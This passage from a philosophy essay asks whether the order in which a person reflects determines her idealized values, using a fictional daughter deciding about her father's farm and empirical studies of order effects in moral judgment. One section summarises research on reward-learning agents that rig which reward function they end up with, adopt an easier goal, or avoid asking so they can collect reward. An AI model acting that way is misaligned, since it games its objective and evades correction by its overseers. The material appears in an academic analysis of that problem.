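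Popper and Hänni also argue that the formula leaves out a kind of moral learning. Someone can learn from experience that mercy matters in a situation where she had thought only about justice. She can't include mercy in her calculation until she notices it. She will therefore tend to undervalue the steps that would teach her new ways of seeing a problem, and may recognize their importance only after taking them.

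### Two value systems and two steps

The designer could avoid choosing one set of values by giving some weight to each set that Nora might end up with. Suppose there are two, one that puts family first and one that counts everyone equally, and he weights them equally. Step X is to find out what care her father will need. Step Y is to find out what the proceeds of the farm could do for people in greater need. X is worth 10 under the family values and 2 under the impartial ones, while Y is worth 3 under the family values and 8 under the impartial ones.

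| Assumption | Value of X | Value of Y | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6 | 5.5 | X |
| 40% family, 60% impartial | 5.2 | 6 | Y |
| Equal weights, impartial values doubled | 7 | 9.5 | Y |

The order changes if the weight on the family values falls below 6/13, or about 46%. The designer therefore needs to know the weights fairly precisely, but Nora hoped to learn from reflection how much weight each set of values deserves. The order can be neutral in aim, since the designer may not want to steer her, but it isn't neutral in justification, because his reason for putting X first depends on how he weighs the two value systems.

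Recalculating after every step doesn't solve this. If learning about her father's needs shifted Nora's weights to 40% and 60%, she would then think she should have started with Y.

### Why there is no agreed scale

Value systems don't come with a common unit, so doubling one set of values isn't cheating. MacAskill and colleagues explain that we usually measure the differences between options by how a theory ranks gambles. If a theory treats B as exactly as good as an even chance of A or C, then A is as far above B as B is above C. We can use such rankings to compare the sizes of differences within a theory, but doubling all of the theory's numbers leaves its ranking of gambles unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the impartial system's choices whether Y should be worth 8 or 16.

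Some philosophers conclude that we can never compare differences in value across theories. Others propose giving each theory the same range, or the same variance, so that none dominates. In Nora's case, the result depends on which options the designer lists. If X and Y are the only options, the family values have a range of 7 and the impartial ones a range of 6, and equalizing the ranges makes X and Y tie. If he also lists doing neither, which nobody wants and which is worth 0 on both systems, the ranges become 10 and 8, and Y leads 6.5 to 6.25.

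MacAskill and colleagues reject both positions. They think some comparisons are obvious. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count presumably agree about the value of a human life. Yet in one of their examples, a rule that equalizes the two views' ranges of value makes a human life worth only a fifth as much on the view that includes animals as on the other view.

But a theory's content doesn't always determine its scale. Suppose someone used to give extra weight to her family and friends, and now thinks that everyone's welfare matters equally. Her family may matter less than she thought, or strangers may matter as much as she thought her family did. MacAskill and colleagues point out that both views rank all actions the same way, but that more is at stake if the second is true.

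The difference can greatly affect how much reflection is worth. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, a student could become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each, or work for a charity and save the lives of 100 strangers. She thinks there is a 95% chance that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and a 5% chance that they matter equally. They calculate that she should be willing to give up a little over sixteen years of a forty-year career to learn which is true. This assumes that if the two matter equally, strangers matter as much as she thought her family did. If we assume instead that her family matters only as much as she thought strangers did, the same method gives about three and a half months.

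MacAskill and colleagues favour a scale of value that is independent of any particular theory, but say that what grounds comparisons between theories needs much more study. Meanwhile, they suggest that a person spread her confidence over versions of a theory with different scales. This would give Nora more weights to set. Popper and Hänni note that weights and scales are entangled. In the example, doubling the impartial values has the same effect on the ranking as raising their weight from 1/2 to 2/3.

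An idealizing subjectivist might use the strength of Nora's feelings as the common scale. But the impartial Nora might be calmer and feel less strongly about everything, which wouldn't show that less was at stake. Refusing to compare the scales can also cause problems. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that several methods that avoid comparisons, including equalizing variances, can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory the person takes seriously. Nora's reflection is itself a sequence, so a designer using such a method could choose an order that is worse by the standards of both value systems.

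### Facts before values

The best reply is to start with the facts and leave disputed values until later. Whatever Nora ends up caring about, she will pursue it better if she knows whether the farm is solvent and whether her father wants to stay there. The formula supports this. If she can learn a fact without giving anything up or changing her values, learning it can't lower the expected value of her best choice, since she can always ignore it. Order also matters least for facts, since Bayesian updates on the same evidence give the same result in any order.

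This works well for plain mistakes. If Nora thinks the farm is losing money because she has misread a column in the accounts, both value systems favour correcting her.

The moral steps still need an order. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on malaria nets. She knows all the relevant facts about both but doesn't know whether she is obliged to buy the nets.

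The factual steps need an order too. Steps X and Y are both factual investigations, and both are worthwhile under either value system, but which one matters more depends on the system. If Nora has to stop early, she may know a lot about her father's needs and nothing about what the money could do for others. She can't learn every fact, so someone has to decide which ones are relevant. The foundation's leader has little reason to study the lives of hens while she is almost sure that they don't matter, although seeing how they live might change her mind. A long enough list of facts could also keep Nora from ever reaching the moral questions.

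The designer also has to decide how vividly to present the facts. The philosopher Richard Brandt hoped to keep reflection free of value judgments, and he wanted people to picture the relevant facts vividly. But a film of a sick child may affect Nora more than a table of death rates. Popper and Hänni cite an experiment in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than when they considered the dilemma in theory. In another, people who believed the choice was real were more likely to give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others than people who faced the choice hypothetically. The studies were small, and a choice that seems real differs from a hypothetical one in more than vividness. Still, they suggest that how a designer presents a situation can affect how people judge it.

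It isn't always clear which steps are factual, either. Popper and Hänni discuss someone who interrupts her boss in a meeting to criticize him. She may know exactly what happened as a result and still wonder whether she was brave or arrogant. Some philosophers think that description and evaluation are inseparable in concepts like these. Nora's winter on the farm also mixes the two. If the designer classifies it as factual, it comes before her brother's argument, and she ends at 0.7 in the toy example. If he classifies it as shaping her values, "facts before values" doesn't determine where it goes.

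Sometimes there is a good reason to settle a question of value first. Nora and her brother might want to agree on how siblings should share the care of a parent before they learn which of them would have to do most of it, since each might otherwise favour whatever rule suited them. John Rawls's veil of ignorance has a similar purpose, asking people to choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

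## The case that every order carries contestable priorities

On the sceptical view, the designer of any order of reflection has to take sides in disputes about value, because any order puts some considerations ahead of others and people can reasonably disagree about which should come first. Even a designer who puts facts first has to bring in values at some point. Brandt tried to avoid this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) by testing desires through exposure to facts and logic alone, which he called "value-free reflection". If such reflection is possible, its designer doesn't have to take sides.

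### Brandt's value-free reflection

Brandt called his test cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt took from real therapies only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic. The person confronts a desire with information that meets four conditions:

- It is relevant.
- She represents it to herself repeatedly.
- She represents it in an ideally vivid way.
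- She does so at an appropriate time.

A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it wouldn't. As Velleman (1988) summarizes the view in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the information comes from the accepted science of the person's day, publicly accessible evidence and logic, and the person considers every item that would have a specific effect on her desires. The designer therefore needs to know only what would affect Nora's desires, and needs no opinion about what ought to matter to her.

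Brandt also excluded the prestige of other people, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, since each could bring in someone's values. So Nora's brother could tell her what the proceeds of the farm would buy, but not that she ought to give them away. Her father couldn't praise her for staying. This would remove some obvious pressure, though perhaps not equally from both sides. Getting her father up every morning for a winter can make her fond of him even if he never praises her, while the case for strangers she will never meet may depend more on moral argument.

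Loeb (1995) places Brandt's test among the "enormously popular" full-information theories of a person's good. Another is Peter Railton's theory, in which an ideal adviser is fully and vividly informed and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Both theories rely on vividness, but David Velleman objected that the same facts can be represented in many ways, which affect desire differently.

Suppose the farm lost £20,000 last year. Nora could picture the loss as her father lying awake over the bills, or as the medicine the money would have bought for someone else. Both pictures are accurate, and she can make either as vivid as she likes. But the first might make her want to stay and help, and the second to sell. She can't choose between them just by aiming for an ideally vivid picture. She could use both, but then she would have to decide which to consider first.

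In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard worried that the vivid awareness such tests require can change a desire without correcting it. If Nora repeatedly pictured her father's physical decline in close detail, she might become too disgusted to look after him, even though she had never been wrong about his condition. Someone who says she should picture his gratitude instead, or picture his decline less often, is already judging which of her desires deserve protection.

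Order also affects which facts are relevant. Vets' bills might leave Nora unmoved in October but upset her in March, when she knows the cows. If a fact is relevant only when it would affect her desires, the bills are relevant in March but not in October. In that case, the designer can't settle which facts are relevant first and then look for a neutral order.

Brandt's test may also favour whatever a person learned first. He accepted that some desires cannot be extinguished because the person acquired them so firmly at an early age, and he counted these as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, since it would count a compulsive eater's desire as rational even when he fully understands the danger to himself. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that facts and logic do not affect.

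The toy example has a similar problem, because a settled attachment moves only a third as far as an unsettled one. Repetition doesn't remove the effect of the order. If Nora alternates between the two steps indefinitely, starting with the winter, her attachment goes back and forth between 0.8 and 0.7. If she starts with the argument, it goes back and forth between 0.2 and 0.3. Both versions of Nora confront the same material over and over, but each keeps the attitude her first step gave her.

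Repeating some steps more often than others can unsettle a settled attitude. Suppose Nora hears the argument three times after a single winter. Her attachment falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and then to 0.6. At 0.6 it is no longer settled, so the third hearing lowers it to 0.3. A designer who chooses how often Nora repeats each step can therefore determine her final attitude.

### The general argument

These difficulties with Brandt's test suggest an argument against any proposed neutral order:

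1. Steps of reflection interact, so the effect of one depends on which others came before it.
2. A person has to take the steps in some sequence.
3. Any reason for using one sequence instead of another ranks some considerations above others.
4. People dispute these rankings, partly because they disagree about the values that reflection is supposed to settle.

Therefore, every order of reflection carries contestable priorities.

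Large experiences are likely to interact. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes choices between a religious and a secular life, and between a life that develops intellect and one that develops empathy. She asks how we can compare what we would love and hate as the different people these lives would make us. Her examples compare different lives, not different orders of the same steps. But if an experience can change what someone loves, it can presumably also change how she responds to the next one.

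Carlsmith gives a reason to accept the last two premises. He has some sympathy for treating full information as a privileged starting point, because someone who has it can learn nothing more from the world, and the rest is up to her. But a reflection procedure needs more detail. Its designer has to decide how to balance principles against intuitions, and whether the person should be imaginative, empathetic or calm. Carlsmith asks why we should trust calm judgments more than heated ones, and what could count as a bias about values if there is no independent truth about them. He suspects that such details bring in object-level value judgments, which concern what matters and not only how to think. The order of steps is one of these details. A designer who wants Nora to hear the argument while she is still detached from the farm is assuming that detachment helps her see what matters.

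One reply, which Carlsmith discusses, is to borrow methods that work where we can check the answers. Suppose people estimated the value of a house more accurately when they inspected it before hearing anyone's opinion. By analogy, Nora should spend her winter on the farm before she hears her brother. Carlsmith asks why a method that we trust for its accuracy should keep its authority where there is nothing to be accurate about. The analogy is also open to dispute, since Nora's father may see the winter as inspecting the house, while her brother may see it as spending three months with the seller.

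Even a perfectly neutral order would arrange a list that someone had chosen. As Murphy points out, Henry Sidgwick and Railton appeal to perfect or full information, whereas Brandt requires only established facts. If cows suffer in a way that science hasn't yet discovered, that fact is on Railton's list but not on Brandt's. Norlin mentions another option, which is to include everything the person could know. This would keep the adviser closer to Nora, but the limits of her imagination would then be part of the standard for what is good for her.

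The designer also has to choose a pace and a stopping point. Suppose a year's rest after the first step would let a settled attachment move freely again. Nora would then end at 0.5 in either order, so the designer decides whether the order matters by scheduling the rest or leaving it out. If he stops her after one step, she ends at 0.8 or 0.2, depending on which step it was, and these results are further apart than if she had taken both steps.

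### How far the argument goes

The conclusion is too strong, because some steps, such as the soil report and the price forecast, lead to the same result in either order. Nora's designer might still have a partisan reason for putting one of them first, but the order would not affect her values. Carlsmith also thinks that few of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or producing helium, however they had reflected. To show that order matters for one of Nora's values, the sceptic has to find steps whose order changes that value.

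Imagining a Nora who has all the information at once avoids the need for a sequence, but it still requires ranking considerations. There may be several such Noras, equally well informed but with different values. Choosing the one most like the actual Nora requires a view about which similarities count, and her father and brother may disagree about whether her loyalty or her sense of fairness is more essential to her.

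The claim that every reason for choosing a sequence involves ranking considerations is also false as stated. A lottery can set the order without any ranking, although the list it draws from may reflect one. Practical reasons needn't involve ranking values either. For example, Nora might hear her brother in October simply because winter hasn't begun.

The sceptic could answer that the calendar can have one-sided effects whatever the designer's reason for following it. In the toy example, hearing the argument in October takes Nora to 0.3. This is a stronger answer than saying that a designer who lets the calendar decide puts convenience ahead of finding the right order. If no order is right, he had nothing to find. And if even indifference counts as a priority, every order carries priorities by definition, so saying so no longer criticises any of them.

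Some rankings are more open to dispute than others, and some have larger effects. Carlsmith notes that people who disagree about the best voting procedure can still all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly. Similarly, Nora's father and brother could disagree about whether she should start with the winter and still agree that nobody should hypnotize her first. In the toy example, a ranking's effect shrinks as settled attachments become easier to move.

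Even if no order is perfectly neutral, some can be more partisan than others. A designer who hides letters from Nora until she has decided to sell the farm acts worse than one who follows the calendar, even if both orders lead to the same conclusion.

### A standard for freedom from steering

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) offer a precise way to distinguish learning what to value from being steered towards it. They study an artificial agent that must learn its reward function, the rule that scores its results, while already trying to score highly. Such an agent has an incentive to end up with a rule that is easy to satisfy.

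In their example, a child who could become a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to choose, and the parent's answer settles it. Being a banker scores 10 under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor scores 1 under the doctor's, so the child scores higher if the answer is "banker".

A learning process is **unriggable** if the agent can't change which reward function it should expect to end up with. At every stage,

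E[R | history so far, policy] is the same for every policy,

where R is the reward function it finally learns, E is the average over what might happen, and a policy is a plan for what to do next.

A process is **uninfluenceable** if the agent only discovers facts about its environment, and these facts determine how likely each reward function is to be the right one:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history),

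where the sum runs over all the environments the agent might be in. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about its environment, but not which reward function is right in that environment.

Suppose a child chooses a career by asking one parent. If the parents are certain to agree, the answer is settled before the child asks, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

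In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of each career is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable, but it isn't uninfluenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines which career is right, so no fact about that family could determine it before the child asks.

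For Nora, choosing which step to take first is like choosing which parent to ask. Call her final values "family" if she ends up in favour of putting family first, and "impartial" if she ends up against it. In the toy example, she ends up with family values if the winter comes first and impartial values if the argument comes first. The process is therefore riggable, and whoever sets the order chooses her values. In the other two rows of the table, the designer is instead uncertain how Nora would respond.

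| What the designer knows about Nora | Chance of family values, winter first | Chance of family values, argument first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| She responds as in the toy example | 1 | 0 | Riggable |
| Each order is equally likely to lead to either set of values, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both orders lead to the same values, equally likely to be either | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |

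The probabilities in the last two rows are identical, so they can't show whether Nora's order matters. In the middle row, there is an even chance that the two orders would lead her to different values. The designer can't exploit this because he doesn't know which order would lead where. If he first gave her a personality test and found that she responds as in the toy example, he could steer her as he liked, and the process would be riggable.

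Unriggable processes can also allow a stranger kind of manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss. Its goal is normally to win, but before the toss it can change its goal to losing. Either way, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent has a reason to make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

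They prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. Applied to the middle row, their construction would assign an equal mixture of the two sets of values to a Nora whose orders disagree. A Nora who reached family values in both orders would get one and a half times those values minus half of the impartial ones. These assignments give the right averages, but it is hard to see why Nora should accept them as what she values.

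Riggable processes have worse problems. In a simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, the agent knew that both parents would recommend medicine, so it avoided asking them and went to collect the banker's money. Because it hadn't asked, it still gave each reward function a weight of 1/2 and expected to score 4.9. By the doctor's reward function, it scored −0.1. An adviser rewarded for satisfying Nora's final values might similarly keep her from hearing her brother if he could lead her to impartial values that were harder to satisfy.

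They also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to follow whatever instructions will be in an envelope in an hour can write those instructions itself. If it is instead told to follow the instructions that would have been there had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing its own. Similarly, the designer could define Nora's values as those she would have reached by following a specified default order. Changing the order she actually follows would then not change what counts as her values.

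But someone has to specify the default. In the simulations, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer was correct by definition, and the standard gives no reason to prefer her to the father. Nora's values are those of the Nora who ends at 0.7 if her default order starts with the winter, and those of the Nora who ends at 0.3 if it starts with the argument. Both definitions are uninfluenceable, but at most one can match the result of any other reasonable default. A lottery can also meet the standard if nobody can replace the draw or change what its results stand for, because the draw is then another fact about the environment. The standard prevents anyone from steering the procedure once it has begun, but it doesn't make the procedure's effects neutral.

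It also conflicts with letting Nora choose the order as she goes. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Nora's values depend on the order, she can't both keep the right to change it and have a process that nobody can steer, because she could steer it herself. Someone who values self-government may see this as a good reason to accept a riggable process, provided only Nora can rig it.

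## How much order changes considered moral judgment

Order changes Nora's values because a rule in the toy example makes it do so. If order barely affects real people's values, a designer can pick any sensible sequence, and finding a neutral one is much less urgent. The first disagreement is therefore about an empirical question, which philosophers and psychologists have begun to test.

### Trolley cases in two orders

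Most of the experiments use the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the version called Switch, someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into its path. Most people accept flipping the switch and reject pushing the man.

Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello found in 2008 that 94% of participants accepted flipping the switch when Switch came first, but only 78% did when they had just considered Push. Views on pushing the man hardly differed, with 46% accepting it in one order and 48% in the other.

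Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed that in several earlier experiments order seemed to change judgments only of actions that people normally find acceptable, and only when an unacceptable action came just before. To test this, they gave fifty people at the University of Göttingen five cases in which a man could save three railway workers by an action that would kill someone else. Half began with Switch and worked towards Push through three intermediate cases, and the other half went in reverse. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether the man should act. Another hundred people judged one case each as a baseline.

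| Case | Judged alone | Group that began with Switch | Group that began with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

The two groups' ratings of Switch differ by 1.4 points, or about 0.95 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Roughly seven in ten people agreed with flipping the switch when that case came first, but about as many disagreed when it came last. Both groups gave Push the same rating. Trap didn't fit the expected pattern, because its rating also fell even though people rated it slightly below the midpoint on its own. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that order can affect judgments of an action people don't find acceptable, as long as it is less objectionable than the one before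 it.

People who began by disapproving were also less likely to change their answer than people who began by approving. Of the twenty who began by rejecting the push, only three had moved to agreement by the end. Of the seventeen who began by accepting the switch, eleven had moved to disagreement. One explanation that Wiegmann and colleagues suggest is that people look for a reason when they forbid something, such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and apply it to the next case, but feel less need to justify what they allow.

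If longer reflection works the same way, a designer who wanted strict conclusions would put the most shocking cases first. Nora might judge selling the farm more harshly if she had just considered a daughter who abandons her sick father at a bus station. The intermediate cases may matter too. The effect was stronger than in earlier studies, perhaps because each case closely resembled the one before, but the experiment didn't test this by varying the similarity.

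Each group had only 25 people, and participants saw the cases in just two of the 120 possible orders. They also had to judge each case before seeing the next, which philosophers don't usually have to do.

### Professional philosophers

In a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, order affected the judgments of professional philosophers, many of whom know these cases well and have thought for years about the principles behind them. The study recruited the philosophers mostly through heads of department and compared them with two groups of non-philosophers. Among philosophers who saw a case like Push before one like Switch, 73% rated the two actions as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who saw the cases in the other order.

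At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, and 46% if they had seen Push first. When the researchers also ordered a pair of moral luck cases to influence answers in the same direction, the gap widened to 70% versus 28%. Among philosophers with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

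A shift in principles is more worrying for a theory of reflection than a shift in verdicts about trolleys, because people apply their principles to new cases. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of the philosophers first reached verdicts influenced by order and then chose a principle to justify them. However, two pairs of cases about killing and letting die had order effects in opposite directions, which made it hard to draw conclusions about that distinction.

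In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether they already knew the cases and had a stable opinion about them. They told some participants to reflect carefully and made them wait at least fifteen seconds after reading before answering. Order effects were no smaller among participants who knew the cases, reported a stable opinion, or were told to reflect.

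Fifteen seconds is very little time. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tried several other ways to encourage reflection, including a financial incentive and a request for reasons, and found that none changed people's answers. Their cases concerned knowledge and reference, and they didn't vary the order. They cite earlier studies in which people disposed to careful thought were no less sensitive to irrelevant factors such as order. This is fairly good evidence that briefly trying to think harder doesn't help, but a year of reflection still could.

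Regina Rini finds it puzzling that experts showed any order effect. If someone asked Peter Singer a question he had written about for forty years, he would remember his answer rather than work it out again. She suggests that the philosophers whose answers changed with the order may have had no settled view, in which case they probably weren't building theories on these judgments. The 2015 results count against this, since people who claimed a stable opinion were just as susceptible to order effects. Rini replies that participants may have understood "stable" differently from the researchers, and that few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable.

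Schwitzgebel himself guesses that order wouldn't sway philosophers who have published several articles on trolley problems. In a preliminary look at published papers, he and Cushman found no strong relation between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they reached. Both points suggest that long study may protect people from order effects. However, authors may not present cases in the order in which they first met them. Michael Otsuka suspects that the order of first meeting has influenced the whole profession. Many moral philosophers accept turning the trolley in a variant called Loop, and he thinks this may be because they first met Loop in discussions of Switch and not of Push, though nobody can rerun the history of the subject to check.

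### Legal cases that push each other apart

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes similar experiments with legal cases. Nearly all the participants were laypeople. In the first experiment, 199 people acted as judges and considered a hospital patient's application to end his life on the premises so that his organs could save two others. In one version he had multiple sclerosis, and in the other he had long-term depression. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the multiple sclerosis application at 57.9 when it came first and 43.4 when it followed the depression case, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. The share who granted it fell from 62% to 39%. Ratings of the depression case didn't change significantly.

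In the second experiment, about 200 people acted as jurors in a murder trial. Three starving sailors were adrift in a lifeboat, and two survived by killing and eating the third. In one version, the captain and the mate secretly chose the apprentice and killed him after he fell asleep. In the other, all three drew lots and the captain, who lost, let the others kill him. Jurors rated the defence in the apprentice's case at 51.5 out of 100 when they considered it first, but at 36.2 when they considered it after the captain's case, a difference of 0.51 standard deviations. Guilty verdicts rose from 71% to 82%, a borderline statistically significant increase. Judgments of the captain's case again hardly changed.

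The order effects were lopsided in both experiments, but in the second, judgments moved away from the earlier case. A third experiment, with 300 people, produced a similar contrast. In the apprentice's case, 71% convicted when they saw only that case, and 92% did when they had judged the captain's case first. Strictly, this shows the effect of judging an extra case, not of order, because the comparison group never saw the captain's case.

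The researchers suspected that jurors had learned from the captain's case that there was a fairer way to choose a victim. If so, telling them about lotteries should have had the same effect. The researchers had a prosecutor mention drawing lots, then tried a vivid account of a real whaling crew that had drawn them, and in another experiment let jurors discuss the apprentice's case in groups. None of these changed verdicts significantly, even though people who read the whaling story were four times as likely to think of a fairer method. Perhaps judging a case affects people in a way that hearing about it doesn't, but the researchers could not explain the effect.

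If a designer can't predict whether an earlier case will move Nora's next judgment closer to her judgment of that case or further from it, they can't easily use the order of cases to steer her. Her values could still depend on the order, as they do when a process is unriggable but influenceable.

### Learning along the way

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that findings like these don't show that intuitive judgments are unreliable. They distinguish updating effects from ordering effects. An updating effect is a difference between groups' judgments measured partway through, when the groups have seen different things. An ordering effect is a difference that remains after everyone has seen everything. Only an ordering effect is order-dependence, which requires people to have completed the same steps.

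Updating effects may be harmless. If a researcher had asked Nora about the farm's solvency after she had read only one document, her answer would have differed greatly depending on whether she had started with the soil report or the price forecast. That difference disappears once she has read both.

The trolley ratings from Göttingen and the legal verdicts have this weakness. People who began with Switch rated it before they had seen any other case, and the researchers did not ask them to rate it again at the end. If asked again, these people might have lowered their ratings, and the two groups might have agreed, though the opposite is also possible.

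Schwitzgebel replies that the philosophers' answers about double effect came after they had seen every case, so the gap between 62% and 46% counts as an ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's standard. He also doubts that experts learned anything from a few short scenarios that would justify changing their verdicts. The first point seems decisive for the double-effect result, which makes that result the best evidence of order-dependence in these experiments, although it was measured at the end of a single questionnaire.

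Horne and Livengood also object that order affects perception, memory, testimony and deliberate reasoning. If we rejected every kind of judgment that shows order effects, we would have very little left to trust. Schwitzgebel agrees, and says the important question is how large and how common the effects are. The comparison with perception is less reassuring for idealizing subjectivists, though, because they have no independent truth to check Nora's values against.

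Sometimes order also carries information. Nora could reasonably respond differently to a quarrel that ends in an apology than to an apology that ends in a quarrel. The sequence is part of what happened, so a designer who reversed it would change the steps themselves. Schwitzgebel thinks trolley problems are different, and it is hard to see what an expert could learn from considering Push before Switch.

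### How many judgments change

Even a real order effect may leave most people's judgments unchanged. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) collected experiments on how the order, wording or context of moral cases affects judgment. She treats the percentage-point difference between two groups' judgments as the share of people whose judgment the presentation determined. If 62% endorse a principle in one order and 46% in the other, the difference is 16 points, so she counts the other 84% as unaffected. Across thirty statistically significant effects, the share unaffected averaged 79.8% and ranged from 60% to 96%.

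Demaree-Cotton is responding to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that these effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to justify belief without further support. He suggested that a 45% chance of error would clearly be too high. She thinks a 20% chance is probably low enough for some initial justification. She also expects firmer convictions to be less vulnerable, since most experiments use strange dilemmas that people have weak opinions about. She gives less weight to the Göttingen results, which supply three of the four figures below 70%, because the groups were so small and the question after each case didn't mention morality.

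If Demaree-Cotton is right, most of a person's values may be the same under any reasonable order, which would help an idealizing subjectivist. But the average combines effects of order with effects of wording, such as whether the story is about "you" or "Jim". It may also understate how many people would change their answers, because the difference between two groups gives only the minimum. If 60% accept an action in one order and 40% in the other, it may be that only 20% of people would change their answers. But everyone would change if the 60% who accept it in the first order would reject it in the second, and the other 40% would do the reverse. Demaree-Cotton assumes that nobody moves against the general trend. This is plausible for trolley problems, but experiments on separate groups can't confirm it.

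The effects might also add up. If three independent features of the presentation each had a 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%,

which is above the error rate that Sinnott-Armstrong considers disqualifying. Demaree-Cotton discusses this objection and replies that she knows of no research on how such effects combine. The results for philosophers provide a hint. Arranging two pairs of cases together changed endorsement of double effect by 42 points, compared with 16 points for one pair. Nora's reflection could include hundreds of steps, although many of them might cancel out.

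It also matters how the 20% is distributed. Everyone might be vulnerable on a fifth of these questions, or a fifth of people might be vulnerable on all of them. In the second case, most people could ignore the order of their reflection, but they would need some way to know that they were not in the vulnerable fifth. Demaree-Cotton suspects that the actual distribution is somewhere between these two.

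Reliability and neutrality also call for different standards. An intuition can be reliable enough to trust for now even if one person in five would have judged differently in another order, but neither order is neutral in effect on that question. If order sways weak opinions the most, it will matter most on the questions that people turn to reflection to settle. Nora, for example, already knows that she shouldn't abandon her father but is unsure about the farm.

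### How a judgment changes other beliefs

A small early difference could last if people adjust their other beliefs to fit it. Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, asked 251 people in the United Kingdom to imagine leading a developing country and deciding whether to approve a coal mine. One adviser argued for the mine and another against it. Before and after the exercise, participants rated their agreement with fourteen of the advisers' claims. Some claims were about values, such as whether the environment should come first, and others were about facts, such as how many jobs the mine would create.

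People who approved the mine and people who rejected it had started with similar views, but each group came to agree more with the claims that supported its decision and less with those on the other side. In a second study, with 600 students, this happened even before participants had to state a decision. It didn't happen when they read about coal, poverty and the environment without having to trade one against another, or when they read about the history of pasta. Weighing the considerations seems to have been enough to shift beliefs, even without an announced decision to defend.

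This resembles the hardening in the toy example. Once Nora leans towards keeping the farm, she may start to think her father is frailer, and charities more wasteful, than she had supposed. Her brother's argument would then have less effect when she heard it. If she leaned the other way first, she might settle into the opposite beliefs, and in either case her beliefs would support one another. Considering facts before values wouldn't fully protect her, because her beliefs about the facts could shift as soon as she began to weigh them.

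The experiment didn't test order, however. The researchers varied which adviser came first only to balance out any effect of order. They also say it is an open question whether the shifts last, and cite evidence that revised beliefs can affect other judgments for several hours. That is long enough to influence the next step of reflection, but this evidence doesn't show that Nora would stay in either state for years.

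### A conversation that shifts values for a while

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), a September preprint, measured changes in value priorities directly. The researchers asked 200 adults in the United States to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas, one after another, and to fill in a questionnaire about their values each time. For the second dilemma, some participants first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told to help people think without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The control group read a fixed set of considerations that the same three models had produced, but couldn't reply to it.

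Compared with the control group, people who talked with an AI model shifted towards personal values and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the model. Most of the shift came from people giving more importance to self-enhancement values, such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had shrunk almost to zero. Participants' opinions of the model didn't predict how much their values shifted.

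This is a test of influence, not order, because nobody took the same steps in a different sequence. The control group also read AI-written text, so the result concerns what conversation adds to such text, not the effect of using AI in general. It does show that a well-behaved adviser can briefly shift someone's priorities without trying to. In Nora's case, the order would matter if she took an important step during the shift and the step's effects outlasted it.

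Deliberate attempts to change people can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which five-minute chatbot conversations designed to shift moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral conversations had none. In another study, a thirty-minute exercise about values still had detectable effects four weeks later.

### Fading or growing

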